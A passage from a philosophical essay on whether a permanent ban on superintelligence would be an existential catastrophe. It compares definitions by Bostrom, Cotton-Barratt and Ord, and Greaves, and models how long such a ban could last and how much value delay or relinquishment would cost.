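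Permanent stagnation has three subclasses. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present technology and never regains it. In plateauing, progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above today's level but far below maturity. In recurrent collapse, humanity goes through a long series of collapses and recoveries, then goes extinct without ever reaching maturity.

In both extinction and stagnation, humanity never reaches maturity. Humanity survives in stagnation, but a civilisation confined to Earth can't survive indefinitely, so the difference is largely one of timing. A species that dies out next year and one that lives happily for a billion years before dying out both fail to reach maturity, which is the formal reason the classification puts the treaty future beside extinction. By the same test, Bostrom does not put humanity in the extinction class if it goes extinct after achieving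 its full capabilities.

### Where value enters

The tests for extinction and stagnation are purely descriptive, so nobody has to judge how good a future is until humanity reaches maturity. Bostrom considers value only at that point, and he calls a flaw "dismal" if it allows only a small part of the value that humanity could otherwise have realised. If a mature civilisation achieves 60 per cent of the value open to it, the outcome is disappointing but surely not dismal, so it isn't an existential catastrophe. The same 60 per cent would still be an existential catastrophe for a civilisation on a permanent plateau, because it never reached maturity.

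The general definition in the same paper does depend on whether the lost development is desirable. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens extinction or the destruction of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". If the best possible future consisted of a few billion people living well with modest technology, a plateau at that level would destroy no desirable development. It would then count as permanent stagnation but not as an existential catastrophe, even though permanent stagnation is supposed to be a class of existential catastrophe.

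Bostrom links never building superintelligence to existential catastrophe by claiming that stagnation could forfeit enormous expected value, since a mature civilisation could support vast numbers of very long and happy lives. Whether this justifies calling stagnation a catastrophe even if people still live good lives is a separate dispute.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) describes how definitions of this kind arise. Someone starts with an evaluative definition and replaces the evaluative language with a description that they believe covers the important actual cases. This makes the concept easier to apply, but it relies on their own beliefs about values and facts, and a person with other beliefs may see a considerable gap between the two versions. Technological maturity looks like a substitute of this sort. Readers who already think that most of the future's value depends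 on vast technological power will barely notice the substitution, but others will find that the definition counts some futures they would call good as catastrophes.

### Does maturity require superintelligence?

A civilisation is technologically mature when its capabilities give it close to the maximum feasible productivity and control over nature. This definition does not mention superintelligence, which appears among Bostrom's examples of what a mature civilisation could do. It could presumably settle space on a large scale with self-replicating probes and modify human biology. It could also build computers powerful enough to run copies of human brains and "entirely artificial types of sentient, superintelligent minds". To conclude that never building superintelligence prevents maturity, we must also assume that a civilisation permanently unable to build such minds would not be mature.

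One could defend the premise by treating the examples as a checklist. Near-maximal control over nature would allow a civilisation to build superintelligent minds, so a civilisation that cannot build them falls short. This makes the premise almost trivial, but it doesn't show that the civilisation falls short by much. The definition only requires capabilities *close* to the maximum, so a civilisation with every ability on the list except one might be close enough.

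The more substantial defence is the empirical claim that unaided human minds might never discover or manage most of the other technologies. This is plausible over a century but much less so over a million years, because ordinary scientists with good computers could get a great deal done in that time. But even if humans made every other invention, productivity might stay well below the maximum, because a superintelligent workforce would presumably also run the economy better. Nobody knows how large this gap would be.

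Bostrom evidently accepts some version of the premise. He writes in the 2013 paper that a technologically mature civilisation would be superintelligent or have superintelligent artificial advisers. The first possibility includes a civilisation of greatly enhanced humans that never builds a superintelligent machine.

He adds in his fourteenth note that a mature civilisation does not have to use every technology, as long as it "could easily and quickly develop and deploy them should it decide to do so". The catastrophe is therefore never being able to build superintelligence, and a world that can build it may decline to do so for as long as it likes without falling into permanent stagnation.

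This helps supporters of a ban less than it seems to. If a government could build superintelligence easily and quickly, a reckless group might be able to as well. A ban meant to prevent extinction would probably have to keep everyone far from being able to build it, as Joy wanted to do by limiting knowledge. The note also assumes that the civilisation can decide to go ahead. If a prohibition is truly irreversible, the technology hardly seems available in the required sense, even if every engineering student knows how to build it.

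According to the same note, a civilisation of superintelligent machines would already count as mature if it were powerful enough to invent the other technologies rapidly. This implies only that superintelligence of that power is sufficient for maturity, whereas the argument against giving up superintelligence depends on its being necessary.

### Five cases

The easiest case is a general freeze, in which all technological progress stops permanently near today's level. This fits the definition of plateauing almost word for word. It counts without any premise about superintelligence, because the frozen civilisation lacks nearly everything on Bostrom's list. The treaty future described at the start is an example, since technology in general levelled off in it.

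A permanent ban on only machine superintelligence is harder to classify. Suppose that medicine ends ageing, automated industry makes everyone rich and people settle thousands of star systems, but nobody is ever able to build a superintelligent machine. This is permanent stagnation if maturity requires every capability on the list, but not if "close to the maximum" allows one large omission. It would be strange to say that this civilisation had plateaued "far below" technological maturity.

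Bostrom's 2009 paper gives a reason to doubt that a ban on superintelligence alone could last. His technological completion conjecture holds that, unless research and development effectively cease, humanity will obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. If people neglected one route to a capability, general progress would eventually open another or make the neglected one so easy that a tiny effort would succeed. He acknowledged that the conjecture would be false if some important capability depended on a technology that people could develop but never did. A lasting ban on superintelligence alone would create such an exception. Anyone who believes the conjecture should therefore expect the ban either to fail or to widen until it stops research generally, becoming a freeze.

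A ban could be set to end when a condition is met, such as researchers proving a design safe. Under the 2013 definition, whether such a ban results in an existential catastrophe depends on what happens later. If humanity meets the condition and goes on to reach maturity, there is no permanent stagnation, however long that takes. If nobody ever meets the condition, humanity never reaches maturity (assuming that maturity requires superintelligence), and the result is permanent stagnation, even though the ban's signatories intended it to be temporary.

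Imagine two worlds whose people lead identical lives for a billion years and then die out. The first world has the plans and factories for superintelligence and is always free to use them, but never does. The second lacks them and can never acquire them, so it is in permanent stagnation. The first is technologically mature if it has the other capabilities too, so Bostrom would have to judge it by its value. On the total view, it realises only a tiny part of what it could, which looks dismal. But a flaw must also be irremediable, meaning that nobody could feasibly fix it later, and these people could change their minds at any time. It is unclear whether the first world counts as a flawed realization before it loses that freedom.

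Slow progress that never stops usually avoids stagnation. If capabilities grew by 0.001 per cent a year, they would double about every 69,000 years, and a billion years would allow more than 14,000 doublings. Humanity would hit physical limits long before then, if it survived. Bostrom similarly argued in 2009 that if reaching a posthuman condition takes very many hard but individually feasible steps, that suggests a long journey rather than a permanent plateau. Difficulty would stop humanity altogether only if the obstacle were of a special kind, such as an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and whose parts engineers cannot test separately.

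Still, progress can continue forever without coming close to maturity. If each century adds half as much capability as the one before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first century's gain, so capability plateaus even though it never stops growing.

In 2002 Bostrom mentioned another way delay might matter. If much of what makes a posthuman world desirable is that people alive today get to live in it, then even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be a shriek, because almost all of those people would have died first. He described this as a deep problem about value and did not try to resolve it. Under that assumption, slow progress and a long but reversible ban could both be catastrophes without being permanent.

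### Catastrophe as lost expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a definition based on prospects instead of final outcomes. They imagined a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition doesn't clearly settle whether this takeover is an existential catastrophe. Denying that it is one seems wrong, since we have the same reasons to avoid it as to avoid other existential catastrophes. But if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent. They therefore dropped the condition of permanence and defined an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

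This can change whether a treaty that permanently gives up superintelligence counts as a catastrophe. As before, the best long future is worth 1 and extinction 0. Suppose the future under the treaty is worth 0.01, and that without the treaty humanity builds superintelligence, with equal chances of the best future and extinction. If nations are also 50 per cent likely to sign, the expected value beforehand is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.255. Signing reduces it to 0.01, a loss of 96 per cent, which is clearly a catastrophe.

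If the chance of success without the treaty is only 1 per cent, signing loses nothing, because the alternative was also worth 0.01. If the chance of success is 50 per cent but nations were already 99 per cent certain to sign, the expected value before signing was about 0.015, so signing loses about a third of it. Greaves suggests that a "large fraction" might mean 90 per cent, or reasonably 50 per cent, and a third is below both thresholds. The treaty future is identical in all three examples, so Bostrom's classification gives the same answer each time, but on the newer definition the answer depends on how dangerous the alternative was and how likely people were to take it.

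Cotton-Barratt and Ord say the difference arises because Bostrom compares humanity with the most optimistic potential it could reach. They call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They note that on Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. They find it more natural to speak of events than of non-events. For example, if life never arises on a suitable planet, they think it is clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

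Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI, human enhancement and the settlement of space as possible future eucatastrophes. She adds that one might count settling space as a eucatastrophe without counting a failure ever to settle it as a catastrophe, because nothing in particular happens when people fail to do something. An event that made settlement much less likely could still count as a catastrophe. By the same reasoning, a treaty against superintelligence could be an existential catastrophe while simply never building it would not be, although Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation includes both cases.

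### Ord's version

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, returned to the language of potential. He defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, in passages quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*. Some potential may survive such a catastrophe, but only very little. He describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures" and distinguishes a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia with "little or no value".

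Ord writes that if our potential greatly exceeds the current state of civilisation, anything that simply locks in the current state would be an existential catastrophe. His example is "an irrevocable relinquishment of further technology progress". He admits that it may seem strange to call a future catastrophic merely because it is far short of optimal. He compares locking in such a future to parents choosing not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may lock in catastrophic results for the child later.

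Ord therefore agrees with Bostrom about the general freeze, but his claim is conditional, and he does not infer the catastrophe from the missing technology alone. His example is also an irrevocable freeze on technological progress in general, so it does not settle whether a ban on superintelligence alone would be a catastrophe.

A comfortable frozen world keeps its people and its civilisation, so in Ord's scheme it would have to be a dystopia, presumably of the kind he says most inhabitants might want. Such a world plainly has some value, which is "little" only compared with what humanity could have had, and how little depends on one's moral theory. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the world might be a dystopia under classical utilitarianism even if everyone permanently enjoyed the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries.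 A reader with a different moral theory could accept Ord's definition and reject that conclusion.

| Case | Bostrom, 2013 | Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Ord |
|---|---|---|---|
| General freeze | Permanent stagnation | Catastrophe if prospects were much better before | Catastrophe if potential greatly exceeds the present |
| Permanent ban on superintelligence alone | Permanent stagnation if maturity requires the ability to build it | Catastrophe if most expected value depended on it | Catastrophe if very little potential remains without it |
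| Ban with an exit | Depends on whether humanity ever reaches maturity | Depends on the chance of exit when the ban begins | Potential survives if exit is a real prospect |
| Capability held but unused | Not stagnation; possibly a flawed realization | Catastrophe if some event makes use very unlikely | Depends on the meaning of "potential" |
| Slow progress that never stops | No stagnation if it reaches maturity | No catastrophe without an event that causes a large loss | No catastrophe while most potential remains |

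The selective ban is the case whose classification is most likely to depend on the definition used. On a strict reading of Bostrom, it is permanent stagnation however well humanity does by other means. For Ord, it is an existential catastrophe only if the rich civilisation spread over thousands of stars has lost nearly everything that mattered. If that civilisation had lost only half its potential, the loss would be immense but not existential. Convergence Analysis proposes calling a lasting loss of this size a "non-existential trajectory change", and adds that the name does not imply the loss is unimportant.

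Whether an unused capability to build superintelligence counts as a loss depends on what "potential" means, which Ord deliberately leaves open. Greaves examines two readings from one of his notes. On the first, potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, so a civilisation that could build superintelligence but doesn't has lost no potential. But on this reading, a world dictatorship would also leave humanity's potential untouched if there were a 1 per cent chance of overthrowing it. On the second, potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course, so the unused capability again causes no loss. Greaves objects that many catastrophes worry us precisely because we don't expect humanity to act so well. She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. If some event established a very firm habit of never using the capability,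 that would then be a serious loss of potential.

Whether a ban with an exit counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on which probabilities one uses. Suppose a treaty bans superintelligence until somebody proves a design safe. Everyone thinks a proof is likely, but none is possible, so the true chance of ending the ban that way is zero from the start. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, so if there is no other way out and the future under the treaty is worth little, the catastrophe occurs when the ban begins. Greaves leans towards probabilities based on the evidence available to the person judging, and by that standard the signatories might reasonably deny that they have caused a catastrophe. On either view, an exit protects humanity's prospects only to the extent that somebody is likely to be able to use it.

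## What would make giving up superintelligence permanent

Permanent stagnation means that humanity never reaches technological maturity. A ban on superintelligence can cause it only if something stops every later generation from changing course. Nobody can tell from the text of a ban whether it will be permanent. Governments might sign a treaty with no end date and repeal it after twenty years, or agree to a five-year pause that no one ever manages to end.

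### What could prevent a reversal

The most direct obstacle to reversing the decision would be a regime that nobody could overthrow. The static world government that Bostrom imagined in 2002 relied on surveillance or mind control, and in 2013 he added that manipulating people's brain chemistry might help make such a regime impossible to remove. In a November 2023 interview with UnHerd, a British online magazine, he said that governments can already collect citizens' calls and messages but have not been able to do much with them. AI could assess everyone's political opinions at once and write a separate persuasive message for each person. He thought a regime that combined this with facial recognition and credit card records might make itself immune to overthrow. None of these tools has to be superintelligent, so a government could use ordinary AI to enforce a ban on superintelligence.

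Stagnation may not require a world government. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and that many places have gone long periods without progress or even declined. But while one region stagnated, others carried on, and their inventions eventually spread. For all of humanity to stagnate this way, every region would have to stop progressing at the same time and not recover.

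People might also lose the means to build superintelligence. If civilisation collapsed, the survivors might be unable to rebuild it because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and minerals that were easiest to reach. Or somebody might discover a way for tiny groups to bring down civilisation, and every attempt to rebuild would fail because nobody could erase the knowledge. Bostrom raised both possibilities, but in 2009 he wrote that it was hard to think of a plausible collapse that humanity would survive without ever being able to rebuild.

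Forgetting how to build AI is an even weaker obstacle. Researchers invented machine learning once without knowing it would work, and their descendants would probably have at least heard rumours that it did.

Finally, even without a tyrant or lost knowledge, humanity might die out while the ban was still in force. A ban that any parliament could repeal at any time would become permanent if an engineered plague killed everyone first. Bostrom feared roughly this in the interview when he said that civilisation was unlikely to stay on track for a thousand years of waiting.

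### The case against long plateaus

Bostrom argues that technology will not stay at one level for very long. The levels at which human life as we know it is possible form a narrow band, with the minimum needed for survival at the bottom and technological maturity far above the top. In every period there is some chance that civilisation will rise above this band or fall below it, so the longer the time considered, the less likely civilisation is to stay within it.

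In 2009 he stated more exactly that a civilisation's pattern of repeated collapse and recovery will end with probability one unless the chance of a break falls towards zero fast enough. He thought a plateau might have "a bit more staying power" because, unlike a cycle of collapses, it is compatible with complete stasis. A very stable political system with great powers of surveillance and population control could preserve the status quo.

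He also wrote that anyone who predicts a deliberate plateau has to explain how enough people would come to oppose a process of invention that looks inexorable, how the decision would reach every country and every underground movement, and why nobody would overturn it in tens of thousands of years. Economic growth makes such a plateau harder to maintain. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had in the previous half-century, the world would be almost 50 times richer by 2100, and one modest-sized country might have as much wealth as the whole world had when he was writing. A great many governments could then afford a project that only the largest companies can afford today.

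His last difficulty was that the explanation must not rely on anything that would itself make people posthuman. If a regime kept its ban in place by using mind-control technology on everybody, he doubted that the result would still be a human condition. This was a good objection in 2009, when his standard was posthumanity, but it doesn't apply to the 2013 standard of technological maturity. A closely controlled population with modest machines is far below maximum productivity, however strange its mental life has become. Tyranny is therefore a possible route to permanent stagnation under the 2013 definition, and the most plausible one.

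The technological completion conjecture strengthens this case, but only while research continues. If the conjecture is right, a ban on superintelligence alone is unlikely to last. But Bostrom noted that one could accept the conjecture and still expect research to stop before the work was complete. A regime that shut down research in general would stop it early, so the conjecture is no evidence against a lasting freeze on research.

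### A ban with a small chance of ending each year

Suppose a ban has a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, regardless of how long it has lasted. The probability that it survives n years is then 0.999 to the power n, which is 90 per cent for 100 years, 37 per cent for 1,000 years and about 0.005 per cent for 10,000 years. Most people who lived under this ban would never see it seriously threatened, but it would almost certainly end within 10,000 years, a hundred-thousandth of the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable.

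The result of this calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that the rate is constant. A regime might become more secure with age, as it trains its successors and as the last people who remember anything else die. If the annual chance of the ban ending started at 0.1 per cent and halved every thousand years, the ban would have a 24 per cent chance of lasting for ever. But the chance has to fall fast enough. If it fell from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000 after a thousand years, one in 3,000 after two thousand, and so on, the ban would still end eventually with probability one.

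We might also be unsure what kind of ban we have. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the ban is unbreakable, and otherwise it has the usual 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year. The probability that it survives 10,000 years is then about 10 per cent, roughly two thousand times higher than in the simple calculation, because a ban that lasts that long is almost certainly an unbreakable one.

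| Annual chance of ending | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| 0.1%, falling slowly as described | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.1%, halving every 1,000 years | 91% | 49% | 24% | 24% |
| 10% chance of zero, otherwise 0.1% | 91% | 43% | 10% | 10% |

After a century the four bans look almost the same, so people could not tell from that experience whether theirs was permanent. The plateau argument is mathematically sound, but it can't rule out a permanent ban unless we know something about how the rate behaves over thousands of years. Nobody has observed a global regime of any age.

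The rate could also rise, because cheaper computers would make cheating easier each decade. A ban that was secure for fifty years might be unenforceable over the next fifty. The calculation also treats all endings alike, although only some lead to technological maturity. A ban might end because researchers had learned to build superintelligence safely, because a secret project had succeeded, or because civilisation had collapsed.

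### How long humanity could wait

A ban on superintelligence that would otherwise end becomes permanent if humanity dies out first, so whether a ban is permanent depends partly on how long people can expect to survive without superintelligence. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates the extinction risk from natural hazards, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and hazards that nobody has identified yet.

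*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of natural extinction were one in 14,000, the probability of surviving that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. If the risk were one in 87,000, the probability would be about one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the annual risk is probably below one in 870,000.

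Only survivors can do this calculation, so a long record of survival might just reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of this bias. If the ability to study one's own past arises by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two. The record would be useless only if that ability always took a long, nearly fixed time to develop, which they found implausible.

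At an annual risk of one in 87,000, humanity would have an 89 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000 years. Its chance of lasting a million years would be 32 per cent if the annual risk were one in 870,000. An even chance of lasting the billion comfortable years of the treaty future would require a far lower annual risk, below about one in 1.4 billion. The actual risk may be that low, since these estimates are only upper limits and even a civilisation with frozen technology could try to deflect an asteroid, but there is no reason in the fossil record to expect it.

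Human-made dangers probably matter more, and the estimate deliberately excludes them. A civilisation that stops developing technology keeps the nuclear weapons and genetic engineering it already has. The record is also of our species' survival, and the species spent nearly all of those 200,000 years without cities or writing, so it is weak evidence of how long an industrial civilisation can last.

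If the annual chance of lifting the ban is h and the annual chance of extinction is m, and both stay constant, the probability that people lift the ban before they die out is h/(h + m). If h is 0.1 per cent and m is one in 87,000, from natural hazards alone, that probability is 99 per cent. It falls to 50 per cent if weapons and engineered diseases raise m to 0.1 per cent. If the ban is so entrenched that h is only one in a million, the probability is 8 per cent even without human-made dangers. Natural hazards are therefore unlikely to make a ban permanent if people might plausibly repeal it within a few thousand years, but wars and engineered diseases could.

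### Enforcement and repeal

Anyone who wants humanity never to build superintelligence seems to face a dilemma. A ban that later generations can lift is only a delay, but a permanent ban requires a power that can enforce it against everyone who will ever want to lift it, and such a power is dangerous in itself. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom accepts that coordination strong enough to monitor the whole world's population, or to censor hazardous information indefinitely, would create "its own very significant existential risks" unless there were adequate safeguards, such risks as permanent stagnation or a flawed future under a repressive totalitarian regime.

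Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a tightly enforced international ban would leave no place where AI development could continue, which makes it more likely that the ban would never end. The enforcement system might also eventually lead to global totalitarianism. With loose enforcement, development would continue in the least cooperative states and in secret programmes.

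The dilemma is real, but a law can be strong in the sense of being very hard to break and still be fairly easy to repeal. Most countries enforce their laws against murder vigorously, yet their legislatures could change those laws next year. In principle, a treaty could combine strict inspections with a regular vote on whether to continue. The inspectors, or whoever commands them, might use their powers to prevent the vote. That risk is serious if the agency reads everyone's messages and much smaller if it only visits factories.

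A narrow ban looks like the best way to avoid a dangerous enforcement system. Governments could prohibit only very large computing clusters, which fill enormous buildings, use as much electricity as a city and need specialised chips that few factories can make. Inspectors could check these without watching what people read or say. The regime that Joy's fears seemed to require was a problem because it would have involved that surveillance.

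This would probably work for a time, but Bostrom warns that hardware and algorithms may keep improving during a pause until superintelligence can run on consumer-grade machines and becomes ungovernable. How soon that could happen depends on the rate of progress. Suppose, as an illustration, that building a superintelligence would take 100,000 of today's chips. If technical progress halved that number every year, it would take about 100 chips after ten years and a single chip after seventeen. If the number halved every five years, getting down to a single chip would take more than eighty years. Physical limits might stop the decline sooner, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so great intelligence may not always need a large power supply.

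As the number fell, governments would have to either let the ban lapse or widen it. They could stop the development of better chips fairly humanely, because there are few advanced chip factories to inspect. Better algorithms would be harder to stop, because a few people can invent one with a whiteboard and some ordinary computers. Preventing that indefinitely would mean policing what researchers think about. A narrow ban therefore avoids the dilemma for some decades, perhaps longer if it covers chips, but only because it is temporary. Making it permanent would require the surveillance that its narrowness was meant to avoid.

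### Whether a pause could become permanent by accident

Since 2023 Bostrom has also worried about the opposite problem, that people will intend a pause and get a permanent ban. In the UnHerd interview he said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He had begun to worry slightly that growing alarm could lead to a "permafrost" in which nobody ever did. He said AI might become so stigmatised that nobody could say anything positive about it. He still thought this unlikely, though less so than a year earlier, and wanted people to be somewhat more concerned about AI than they were.

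Bostrom's 2026 paper describes how a short moratorium might turn into "a de facto permaban". One way is through procrastination. A society might put off superintelligence each time the agreed date arrived, like a swimmer who stands at the edge of cold water, always intending to jump in a minute. Delay could also continue indefinitely even if everyone was perfectly consistent. If the people in charge are always neither very old nor very ill, it may always be in their own interest to wait a few more decades, and by then others with the same interest will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but he is more concerned about an international body with broad discretion over timing. That body would have another reason to wait, because the public would blame it for a disaster after it lifted the ban but would hardly notice the cures that never arrived.

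He thinks the risk depends a good deal on how the pause comes about. If the leading company pauses to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a mass movement against AI rather than a technical judgement about safety. A tightly enforced global ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no competitor is left to end it.

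wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests an economic mechanism. Recent progress has depended on an enormous flow of investment, and once a pause had broken the momentum, investors might be hard to win back. That is plausible for a decade or two. But the post also allows that computing hardware would go on improving, which would make each new attempt cheaper, so lost momentum by itself looks like a cause of delay and not of permanence.

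In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, his reply to the interview, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) agreed that never building advanced AI would be tragic, but thought it would be incredibly hard to get everyone to pause and just as hard to keep the pause going indefinitely. He put the chance of never building it at between 1 and 10 per cent, assuming that the technology is not especially difficult and civilisation survives the next few decades. He thought they disagreed partly because Bostrom, as a philosopher, tends to think in terms of permanent equilibria, and he doubted that choices made now would bind people so far ahead.

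He also quoted Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who considered overreaction a real risk but a far smaller one than underreaction. In 2022, Bensinger had written that MIRI's leaders thought never building advanced AI would be the worst catastrophe in history and would mean losing nearly all of the future's value. If MIRI's leaders, who are among the people most alarmed about AI, think this, a ban would have influential critics among its own supporters from the start.

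Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, found the worry about giving up superintelligence permanently close to crazy, though she said she might be missing something. She compared it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argued that people will not forget about superintelligence if it is as valuable as its advocates think. She also objected to the assumption that the present generation is so much more capable of acting than later ones that it should make a huge sacrifice to keep the decision for itself.

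Grace is right that forgetting and reluctance are poor explanations for a permanent ban. A stigma would have to survive hundreds of generations, and one rich and curious society could end it. Her argument is weaker against a regime that prevents people from acting on what they remember. Bostrom's worry, in the fuller transcript that Mowshowitz quotes, was that AI tools for surveillance, propaganda and censorship might lock in whatever orthodoxy prevailed in five or ten years. Stigma would then only have to last until those tools were in place.

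People might also make a pause permanent on purpose. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes a strategy that begins with a global pause, which its supporters hope will last for decades. They might use the time to prepare for the end of the pause, through research into making AI safe or human beings more intelligent, or they might "fortify" the pause so that it can last indefinitely. Governments could begin with the same treaty in either case.

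## The value lost by building never, late or now

Whether a truly permanent ban on superintelligence would be comparable to extinction depends on how much humanity would lose. Bostrom's estimates of the loss are so large that almost any gamble on building superintelligence looks better than giving it up, but they also make the loss from even a very long delay look small by comparison.

### How many lives are at stake

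The most cautious estimate in Bostrom's 2013 paper assumes that people never leave Earth. If the planet stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there will be 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten million billion) lives of about a hundred years each. This is roughly the treaty future described at the start, though a world of eight billion people would have eight times as many lives.

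If biological humans settled other planets, he estimates a total of at least 10³⁴ years of life, or about 10³² lives. This covers every galaxy they could reach in a universe whose expansion is accelerating. He assumes one suitable planet for every thousand stars, each supporting a billion people for a billion years.

The total is far higher if human minds can run on computers: at least 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Bostrom assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of a single star could power 10⁴² operations a second, enough for 10²⁵ minds at once, and stars last five billion years on average. (He also gives the total as 10⁷¹ operations, but his assumptions imply about 10⁷⁸. The number of lives does follow from them.)

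He concedes that several of these inputs are debatable, but says that an error of a few orders of magnitude would hardly matter. That is true of the number of habitable planets, but less so of the assumption that a computer running a copy of a brain would have experiences. If it wouldn't, the 10⁵² lives would be worth nothing, and the best available future would be the one with 10³² lives.

### The break-even chance of success

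Suppose that value is proportional to the number of lives and that extinction in the near future is worth zero. Never building superintelligence is then worth 10¹⁶ lives. Building it is worth p × 10⁵² lives, where p is the chance that it goes well and humanity fills the reachable universe with minds. Building is better whenever p is greater than 10¹⁶/10⁵², or 10⁻³⁶, which is about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 120 times in a row.

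This threshold varies widely with the assumptions, and it is tiny only if superintelligence is the only way to reach most of the possible future lives. If only biological lives count, the threshold is 10⁻¹⁶, about the chance of a fair coin landing heads 53 times in a row. If a civilisation without superintelligence could still settle the stars with ordinary humans, it would have 10³² lives, and the threshold would be 10⁻²⁰. But if that civilisation could also copy human minds onto computers, it might reach 10⁵² lives, and building superintelligence would then add risk and gain nothing.

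The calculation also assumes that the ban is certain to last. If there is a one-in-a-million chance that a later generation overturns it and succeeds, the ban is worth about 10⁻⁶ × 10⁵², or 10⁴⁶, lives. Building now is then better only if its chance of success is above one in a million. Nobody could be sure to 36 decimal places that a treaty would last for ever, so the lowest thresholds never apply to a real choice. Someone who counts lives should compare the chance of success now with the chance that people end the ban and succeed later.

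### The same ranking without numbers

As the opening section showed, maxipok ranks any gamble with some chance of success above a ban that is certain to be permanent. It therefore gives the same ranking without population estimates.

A supporter of the ban might instead appeal to maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. The worst case under the ban seems to be a billion comfortable years, while the worst case of building is extinction. Bostrom rejects maximin because no policy eliminates the risk of extinction. For example, a physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy a billion years ago might reach us at any moment. Since the worst case is imminent extinction whatever we do, maximin implies that everyone should enjoy the present as if there were no future. This is a fair objection to the rule, and it also means that maximin doesn't support the ban.

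If superintelligence had no chance of going well, building it and banning it would both score zero under maxipok, so the rule would give no reason to prefer a billion good years to extinction next year. Bostrom's concession that one existential catastrophe can be preferable to a worse one covers this case, but comparing the two catastrophes requires some standard other than maxipok. He offered the rule on the grounds that altruism is scarce and should go where it does the most good.

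The rule can also favour a ban that people might lift. If there is an 80 per cent chance that they eventually lift it, and a 90 per cent chance that superintelligence then goes well, the ban has a 72 per cent chance of an acceptable outcome. That is better than building now with a 50 per cent chance of such an outcome.

### What delay costs

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, calculated how many possible lives humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10²⁵ computer minds, humanity would lose about 10³⁸ lives for every century of delay, or 10²⁹ a second. If each star instead supported ten billion biological humans, humanity would still lose more than ten trillion lives a second.

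Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritize safety over speed in developing technology, even though these numbers seem to favor speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of decades loses a tiny fraction of what they could support, while extinction loses all of it. He estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

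Under a simple model, his estimate is, if anything, too low. Suppose a successful future produces value at a constant rate until a fixed date T years from now, and the chance of success is P. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/T of the value. Adding one percentage point to P makes up for this loss if D is no more than T × 0.01/(P + 0.01). If T is a billion years and P is nearly 1, this limit is ten million years. If P is instead 50 per cent, the limit is almost twenty million years, and if T is also raised to five billion years, it is almost a hundred million.

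However, this estimate counts only the value lost through delay, and humanity might also die out while it waits. If the annual risk of extinction is one in 87,000, the upper estimate for natural hazards used earlier, then about 1,700 years of waiting cancels an improvement in the chance of success from 50 to 51 per cent. If weapons and engineered diseases raise the annual risk to 0.1 per cent, twenty years is enough to cancel it. The percentage point in Bostrom's estimate therefore has to be the gain left after subtracting the risks of waiting.

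The EA Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste* notes that people often use the phrase for the value lost through extinction, although Bostrom's paper is about the value lost through delay. The distinction matters for a ban because a thousand-year ban would waste about a millionth of a billion-year future, while a permanent ban would waste nearly all of it. Anyone who accepts these population estimates and the total view has an overwhelming reason to prefer "later" to "never", and almost no reason to prefer "now" to "later" except the risk that something goes wrong in the meantime.

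### When the Earth-bound future is worth more

Not everyone measures a future by the number of lives in it. Let v be the value of the Earth-bound future as a fraction of the value of success (the t of the opening section). If building superintelligence leads either to success or to extinction, building it is better than never building it only if the risk of extinction is below 1 − v.

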